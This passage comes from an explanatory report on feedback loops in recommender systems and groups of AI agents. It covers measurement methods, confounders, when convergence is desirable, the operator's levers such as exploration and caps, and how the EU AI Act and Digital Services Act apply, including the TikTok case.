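Here α measures how readily users accept recommendations. The formula has the same form as the settled level in the one-line model, with σ as the stable signal and ασ² as the gain. If α is 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 hardly changes, one of 0.5 appears as 0.67, and one of 0.9 appears as 4.7. Solving the formula for σ recovers the original strengths.

The researchers then calculated the share of ratings that the recommender seemed to have affected. The share was 4 to 5 per cent for Jester, a collection of joke ratings from a site without a recommender, and 27 per cent for Netflix. Across three increasingly large datasets from the film site MovieLens, it rose from 28 to 30 to 38 per cent, which the researchers attribute to effects building up over time. On Netflix, the first season of a television show usually had a higher score than the second, as expected if people need a recommendation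 to start a show but not to continue it.

Wine and beer ratings scored 15 to 22 per cent and fine foods 12 per cent, which surprised Sinha and colleagues. They suggest that drinkers judge common features, such as a wine's age, in similar ways. If so, the method can mistake shared taste for a recommender's influence. It also assumes that every pattern's gain is below 1 and that true preferences outweigh the recommender's effects, so it is least reliable for the strongest loops.

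Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a platform can change what people do. If z(u) is what user u does now and z_f(u) is what the user would do if the platform took action f, its performative power over N users is

P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Testing any one action gives a lower bound on the largest effect a platform could have, because its most effective action has at least as large an effect as the one tested. One simple action is to swap the top two items on a page. In data on search advertising, an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first position than in the second, an increase of 21 per cent. To extend this to the whole platform, Hardt and colleagues assume that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks on. This assumption holds for a single page view but not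 for a loop, in which one listener's plays change the next listener's list.

Outsiders can make such measurements with volunteers' help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent on average. Where Google also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, these and the lower position together reduced clicks by 66 per cent.

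These figures measure only the link from outputs to behaviour. To estimate the loop gain, researchers would also have to measure how much extra clicks raise a page in later rankings. The extension can't do that because it changes only what its own users see. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm.

Test accounts let outsiders follow a personalised loop for longer. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing accounts that follow fixed scripts with AI agents that have varied personas. Researchers could start two identical accounts, have one watch an extra cycling video, and track how far their feeds diverge. They could also compare each feed with a purely chronological one. But a few hundred accounts hardly affect what a large platform learns from everyone, so test accounts can't measure a loop that runs through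 the whole audience.

An anonymous technical disclosure from 2026, *Feedback Loop Intensity Monitoring and Automatic Intervention for Recommendation Systems*, proposes a ratio that an operator could monitor continuously. It divides a topic's share of what one user is shown by its share of what all users are shown. If cycling makes up 12 per cent of a user's feed and 3 per cent of all feeds, the ratio is 4. The system reduces the ratio if the user has shown independent interest, for example by searching for cycling or following cyclists. It adds alternatives to the feed or caps the topic when the ratio exceeds certain thresholds.

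The disclosure's abstract reports no test, and the ratio has two weaknesses as evidence of a loop. First, it misses convergence across a whole platform. If football grows from 10 to 60 per cent of everyone's feed, every user's ratio stays at 1. Second, recommendations can prompt searches. A user who starts searching for cycling because of the feed would seem to have an independent interest in it, and the adjusted ratio would fall even as the loop grew stronger.

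| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of successive changes | Three versions of a model | Loop gain | Outside trends look like feedback |
| Separating effects from ratings | One table of ratings | Share of ratings affected | Shared taste looks like feedback |
| Performative power | Ability to rearrange what people see, or data on position effects | Effect of outputs on behaviour | Leaves out the link back |
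| Feedback loop intensity | Records of feeds, searches and follows | How specialised a user's feed is | Misses changes that affect everyone |

### False alarms and misses

Real differences in quality are the most obvious source of false alarms, and the open-loop baseline measures them. The baseline has to come from the same population as the copies. In the Music Lab experiment, the language models chose less evenly than people even when they saw no counts, so anyone who used people as the models' baseline would have wrongly attributed that difference to the loop.

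Noise in the measurement of people's tastes can also concentrate recommendations without a loop. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) considers a recommender that is designed to give each person what they want but has only a noisy signal of their taste. Suppose 10 per cent of people prefer jazz and the rest prefer pop. If the signal is pure noise, the best guess for everyone is pop, so the system never recommends jazz.

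With less noise, jazz's share of recommendations depends on how much noise there is. If the noise follows a bell curve with the same width (standard deviation) for both groups, Haupt's model implies that jazz makes up about 6 per cent of recommendations when that width is half the distance between the groups' average signals. When the width equals that distance, jazz's share is under 1 per cent. Haupt proves that symmetric noise of this kind cannot raise the minority's share of recommendations above its share of the population.

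Other kinds of noise can raise a minority's share of recommendations above its share of the population. If jazz fans are 10 per cent of the population, and all of them send the same ambiguous signal as an equal number of pop fans, the recommender may give both groups jazz. Jazz then makes up 20 per cent of recommendations, which is the maximum and twice the jazz fans' share of the population.

Comparing recommendations with people's true tastes would confuse the effects of noise with those of feedback. A better baseline uses the same recommender with equally noisy data, and only stops its outputs from affecting its future inputs. The amount of data also matters, because a closed-loop copy that learns from a tenth of the users will usually have noisier signals than the full platform, and may look more concentrated for that reason alone.

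A short test can miss a slow loop. With a gain of 0.9, three round trips produce only 27 per cent of the long-run effect, and reaching 90 per cent takes 22, which is almost two years if the operator retrains the model once a month. The operator can instead measure the gain from a perturbation in a few rounds and use it to calculate the long-run effect. But small errors in the measured gain matter when it is close to 1, because a gain of 0.9 multiplies the stable signal by 10 and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20.

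An operator who tries to improve the measure can also hide the loop. The feedback loop intensity proposal uses one number both to trigger interventions and to report the system's health. Capping cycling videos lowers that number whether or not the user's interests broaden, and the system could replace them with similar videos labelled "triathlon". A music app could lower its Gini coefficient by playing obscure songs when nobody is listening. Periodically repeating the full probe, with measures that affect neither the ranking nor staff bonuses, would help to reveal this.

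### Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have tested parts of the probe on deployed systems, but none of these studies carried out all six steps on such a system. The country experiment found leaks between groups, and the browser extension measured one link of a possible loop. Sinha and colleagues used real ratings, but could compare their scores only with general knowledge of which sites had recommenders. Hardt's gain estimate is a theorem that has not been tested in the field. The original Music Lab had real listeners, a baseline and eight parallel worlds, but its researchers built the site for the experiment.

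Krauth says such tests are rare because changing a large platform's recommender may take several engineering teams and could reduce revenue, and often only the company's own researchers can see the data. Most researchers therefore use simulations, whose results depend on how the simulated users choose. In Holzleitner and colleagues' simulations, each user picks one of 30 recommended items at random and nearly always rates it highly, so the new data contain almost no information about taste beyond what the recommender already predicted. This probably makes the loop stronger than it would be with real users.

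Groups of AI agents are easier to test because an operator can copy the whole system, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their parallel worlds. The operator can also check the probe by building one version with a loop of known gain and another with no loop. A reliable probe should recover the gain in the first and detect no loop in the second. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with artificial ratings, and their score rose with the strength of the built-in recommender.

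## How to decide whether convergence is wanted

A probe can show that a loop concentrates attention or influence, but not whether anyone should stop it. Suppose four systems each offer five options. In each system, one option ends up with 80 per cent of the choices and the others with 5 per cent each:

- Agents that check each other's arithmetic settle on the correct total.
- Agents that share files settle on one way of writing dates.
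- Listeners settle on the song that a café once left on repeat.
- Listeners settle on a song that the app promotes because it pays the lowest royalty on it.

All four have a Gini coefficient of 0.60 and an effective number of about 1.5 options. Few people would want to undo the first two results, but many would object to the others. Five questions help to separate them:

| Question | Correct total | Date format | Café's song | Low-royalty song |
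|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would independent runs agree? | Yes | Not usually | No | Yes |
| Does the result match independent judgement? | Yes | There is nothing to match | Only by luck | Only by luck |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, if someone finds a mistake | Only by switching together | Often, if other songs stay visible | Only if the operator agrees |
| Who gains or loses? | Nearly everyone gains | Most gain, and some pay to switch | One band gains and equally good ones lose | The operator gains and other bands lose |
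| Did those affected choose it? | They would accept it after checking | Usually | No, they followed a list | No |

When separate runs agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of timing, but the runs may share a bias. The loop between an image generator and a captioning model, for example, reached the same few themes from almost any prompt. Runs that use different models, or people, are therefore better evidence than runs that use copies of one model.

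An operator has to collect independent judgements before people see the system's output, then compare them with the view people later converge on. On a contested question, a match shows only that the system reflects what people already thought. A mismatch is not always bad, since people may learn something by discussing the question.

Reversibility matters most when the other answers are uncertain, because an operator can risk a mistake that is easy to undo. The operator can test reversibility by promoting a rival above the leader and checking whether the leader recovers its position. But some loops remove the alternatives an operator would need to go back to. For example, a restaurant without customers closes, and a model trained only on its predecessor's text may never mention a rare disease again.

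An average gain can hide losses for some users. If 90 users each gain one unit and 10 each lose five, the average gain is still 0.4. Clicks are poor evidence of consent, because people click on what the system shows them and the loop may have changed what they want. Offering a real alternative and seeing who takes it is a better test of consent.

### When a group converges on the truth

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies groups that follow the DeGroot rule and whose members start with independent estimates that are correct on average. As such a group grows without limit, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the social power of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

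The group's accuracy depends on its effective number of sources. If a hub keeps a fifth of the influence, that number cannot exceed 25, even if a million people join.

Accuracy doesn't require equal influence, though. If 1,000 members of a group of a million share all the influence equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.999, but the group is as accurate as 1,000 independent members. An operator who cares about accuracy should therefore watch the largest share and the effective number of sources rather than the Gini coefficient.

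The theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate consensus when the agents share a bias. If every agent runs on the same model and that model overestimates by 10, the consensus will also be 10 too high, however evenly the agents share influence.

### When agreement comes too early

Early agreement can stop a group from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his simulations, scientists repeatedly tested whichever option looked better and shared the results with their contacts. Communities in which everyone heard from everyone agreed faster but were more likely to abandon the better option for good.

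As a simplified example, suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. Five hospitals each try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if the results they know of show a cure rate below half.

If the hospitals pool their results, there is a 6 per cent chance that fewer than 25 of the 50 patients recover. In that case, all five hospitals drop the better treatment and no new evidence arrives. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 17 per cent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000. Sharing makes each hospital more likely to be right at first, but it also makes a permanent mistake by the whole group more likely. Hospitals that wait and share their results later can get the accuracy of pooling with less risk of a permanent mistake, as long as at least one is still using the better treatment.

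*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only in a small range of hard problems, where the evidence is weak. With 100 patients per hospital instead of ten, the chance that pooled results mislead everyone is a few in a million. Delaying agreement is therefore most useful when early data are scarce and the system gets outcome data only for what it selects, as in the police example.

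### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Convergence on an accurate algorithm can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study employers who can rank applicants themselves or use shared software. They prove that, under some common models of ranking errors, each employer can do better by using the software even though all of them would do better if none of them used it.

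Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong. Each employer ranks the applicants, and the two choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. An employer's own assessment puts the strong applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the software does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the strong applicant is equally likely to come second or third.

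| Who uses the software | Either employer hires the strong applicant | Each employer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88% | 44% each |
| One | 91% | 50.5% with software, 40.5% without |
| Both | 85% | 42.5% each |

Each employer improves its own chance by using the software, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When the software underrates the strong applicant, both employers make the same mistake, whereas two separate assessments would give the applicant a second chance. In this example, the loss disappears if the software is right more than 76 per cent of the time.

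This harm can occur without a feedback loop, but a loop can cause the same uniformity. In the web-search simulations, for example, a model's answers became alike as it read articles based on its earlier answers.

### When agreement is the benefit

When agents are choosing a standard, the benefit comes from agreement itself. In the naming game, 24 agents chose among meaningless labels. If they split evenly between two labels, only 132 of the 276 possible pairs use the same one. If all 24 use one label, every pair matches, and because the labels are meaningless, it hardly matters that a large model set the shared one.

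A standard can still be a poor one, as Arthur's work on technological lock-in showed. An inferior format can survive even if every agent would prefer another, because no agent gains by switching alone. An operator can solve this by setting a date for all agents to switch, or by providing software that translates between formats.

Standardising as little as necessary also helps. Agents can use the same date format and still disagree about what happened on a given date. If the shared label were a medical diagnosis instead of a meaningless string, convergence on the largest model's choice would need an independent check.

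### When less concentration has a cost

Reducing concentration can make another outcome worse. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a social network of 500 users, played by GPT-4o-mini with personas drawn from a US election survey. Users could post, repost and follow one another, and each user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from others.

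In the base version, posts with more reposts were more likely to fill the other five places. The chronological version filled them with the newest posts, and a "bridging" version favoured posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Feed | Gini, followers and reposts | Most-followed account | Link between partisanship and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
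| Base | 0.83 and 0.94 | 203 followers | Weak |
| Chronological | 0.51 and 0.73 | 56 followers | Stronger than in the base version |
| Bridging | Slightly higher than in the base version | 168 followers | Much weaker than in the base version |

The chronological feed removed the feedback loop in which popularity increased visibility, and attention became much more equal. But attention also became more strongly correlated with how partisan users were. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the feed. The bridging feed weakened that correlation but made attention slightly less equal.

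A stronger correlation between partisanship and follower numbers doesn't necessarily mean that extreme users gained followers. In the base version, the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1 per cent of the differences in follower numbers. Early luck may have explained much of the rest. If the chronological feed removed some of that luck, the correlation would rise even if partisans had the same small advantage as before. Comparing the average follower counts of extreme and moderate users would settle this.

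Larooij and Törnberg also conclude that unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their base version is weak evidence for this, because popularity determined half of each feed. The chronological version is a better test. Its Gini coefficient was still 0.51, higher than the roughly 0.21 expected if users had handed out the same number of follows at random.

It is hard to know how far to trust simulated users. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of increasing exposure to verified news on 13,835 simulated users. Moving such news up the feed had the largest effect on engagement with it. The researchers compared one of the three interventions, adding more news, with a similar study of people and found an effect in the same direction. That supports using simulations to decide what to test first, but it is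 little evidence of their accuracy on follower networks that develop over thousands of steps.

### The operator's levers

An operator who wants to weaken a loop can choose between several levers, each with a cost:

| Lever | Effect on the loop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Collects evidence on items the loop has ignored | Worse recommendations in the short run |
| Exposure caps | Limit any item's share, whatever its gain | Some people don't get an item they want |
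| Slower updates | Make each trip round the loop take longer | Old errors and outdated facts last longer |
| Fresh outside data | Strengthen the stable signal | Expensive to collect, and its authors may have used the system |
| Leaving the loop alone | None | Any harm continues and may become permanent |

Exploration means showing some items at random. Suppose an app makes a million recommendations a week from 10,000 songs and picks 5 per cent of them at random. Each song then gets about five random displays a week. If a fifth of listeners like a typical song, the app needs 64 displays to estimate that share to within about five percentage points, which takes 13 weeks. If people like the random songs half as often as the ones the app would otherwise pick, the number of recommendations they like falls by 2.5 per cent during those weeks.

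A cap is more certain to reduce concentration. If no song can have more than 20 per cent of displays, the effective number of songs is at least five. But if 40 per cent of listeners would have chosen one song independently, the cap means that only half of them can be shown it. The cap limits a song's lead whether that lead is deserved or accidental. Similarly, giving all agents equal influence underuses an expert's knowledge.

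Slower updates mainly delay convergence. In the one-line model, updating monthly instead of weekly doesn't change the settled level. The delay is useful if someone is watching for problems, or if it preserves independent first opinions, as in the model of an AI that averages everyone's views.

Outside data can change where the loop settles, but only if the people who supply the data judge independently. Penalizing large predictions and keeping old training data can also limit a retraining loop, under the conditions described earlier.

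One correction is rarely enough, because a loop can recreate a disparity after an operator has removed it. For this reason, De Pasquale and colleagues recommend setting a goal for a whole period rather than a single moment. Correcting every recommendation separately may greatly reduce engagement, while balance over time can keep creators from leaving. They also note that perfect predictions would not solve the problem, because ranking itself concentrates attention. The restaurant re-ranking test changed the ranking directly and lost some accuracy.

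An operator can reasonably leave the loop alone if the result is correct or useful, or if the gain is low and people can easily reverse the result. The operator should still keep records and repeat the probe, since either condition can change.

### When diversity methods fail

Some of these levers can backfire if both users and creators adapt. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's tastes and each creator's style as a direction in space. In this model, each recommendation moves users toward content they like and away from content they dislike, and moves creators toward users who like their work and away from those who don't.

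Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither creators nor users change too fast, everyone eventually ends up in one like-minded group or two opposite ones. Random exploration guarantees that minimum chance. The proof shows that, from almost any starting point, some sequence of recommendations leads to one of these two outcomes, which the system then can't leave. Given unlimited time, such a sequence eventually occurs.

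The theorem gives no speed, but simulations with 50 creators and 100 users polarised within 1,000 steps. The researchers also tried recommending only from the creators closest to each user's tastes:

| Creators available to each user | Variety in a user's feed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Polarisation is 1 when all creators are identical or exactly opposite. Fifty creators with random styles would score about 0.27, so in the last row the creators had hardly converged. When every creator could reach every user, they all faced similar audiences and adapted in similar ways. With narrow lists, each creator kept a separate audience.

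But each user saw almost no variety as a result. An operator therefore has to decide whether to aim for variety within each person's feed or across the platform, because increasing one can reduce the other.

In simulations that started from real film ratings, a larger bonus for diverse recommendations increased the average distance between creators but also increased polarisation. Creators split into two equal camps at opposite extremes are far apart on average, so an operator who tracked only the average distance would have thought the bonus was working.

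In this model, nobody new joins and nothing outside the platform influences anyone. Polarisation fell when the researchers kept some of the users' characteristics fixed, which they suggest may be why real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts. The result is a reason to test exploration over many rounds rather than abandon it, because exploration can still correct estimates of quality when tastes and content are fairly stable.

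### Who should decide

Operators know their systems best and can change them, but they also have a commercial interest in the result. Many platforms earn money from engagement, and Larooij and Törnberg cite earlier work in which chronological feeds often reduced it. Operators also shape the evidence. Stoecker and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of bias in retraining loops. Seventeen had at least one author from industry, and industry studies were among the most likely to measure performance.

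The operator's interests sometimes match everyone else's, since a music app that drives away new bands may eventually lose listeners. But we can't rely on this in the low-royalty case, where the operator profits from the convergence itself.

One argument for leaving loops alone is that correcting them gives companies too much power. The company has to decide what people should see, and its decision may be wrong or self-serving. A ranking by clicks at least responds to what users do.

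An operator who leaves a loop alone is still responsible for it, because the operator chose the ranking rule, the training data and the update schedule, and none of the alternatives is neutral. Ranking by popularity favours items that became popular early, a chronological feed favours people who post often, and a random feed ignores quality. But being responsible for the loop doesn't mean that a particular intervention would improve it. The case for acting is strongest when the operator knows about a harm, can reduce it with little effort, and serves people who can't easily leave.

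Who should decide also depends on what is converging. For a factual question, an outside check should count for more than the preferences of the operator or the users. The people who use a standard are best placed to choose it, and listeners can choose between feeds if the alternatives are easy to find. A company can mostly decide how its agents divide up work. But if those agents decide who gets a loan, the applicants bear much of the harm from a shared error, so they need protection that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

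### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in service. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any loops that remain.

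The rule covers a narrow set of loops. The Act lists credit scoring and law enforcement among its high-risk areas, so the rule could apply to a lender's model or a police-allocation system, but it normally wouldn't apply to a music app. The wording is about bias, so it may not cover a loop that narrows everyone's choices equally. It is also unclear whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it reads its own notes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness rules more generally.

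As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys.

These dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years while its loop kept running. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

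The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) already applies, and it covers the large recommenders that Article 15 mostly leaves out. Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* puts the threshold for "very large" at 45 million EU users and notes that Article 35 also requires platforms to reduce the risks.

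The listed risks include harm to mental wellbeing, discrimination and threats to media pluralism. Concentration could therefore matter as a cause of one of these harms, but it is not a breach by itself. The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. That version can still rank posts by overall popularity, so it may remove the feedback loop through one user's history but keep the one through the whole audience's behavior.

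Platforms carry out these risk assessments themselves, so commercial interest is again a problem. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European board that reports on the assessments should examine them critically and draw on research by academics and civil society. For AI inside a very large platform, the 2026 amendment makes the platform's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the starting point for checks under the AI Act.

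A case against TikTok is testing how the Digital Services Act applies to a feedback loop. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a press release of 6 November 2026, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image. The Commission preliminarily finds that TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards both fall short. A platform-wide Gini coefficient could show no sign of this harm, because each user could be stuck on a different set of videos.

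The European Commission and TikTok disagree about whether users can reverse the loop. In Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says users cannot easily escape, while a TikTok spokesperson says users have direct control over what they see. A test could have accounts watch one kind of video, then skip or reject it, and measure how long the feed takes to return to its earlier mix.

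The finding is not final, and TikTok rejects it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The first fine on a very large platform under the Act was €120 million, for X. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that it concerned misleading verification badges, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and limits on researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern a feedback loop, but access to public data would help outsiders look for loops. They would also need records of what each user saw.
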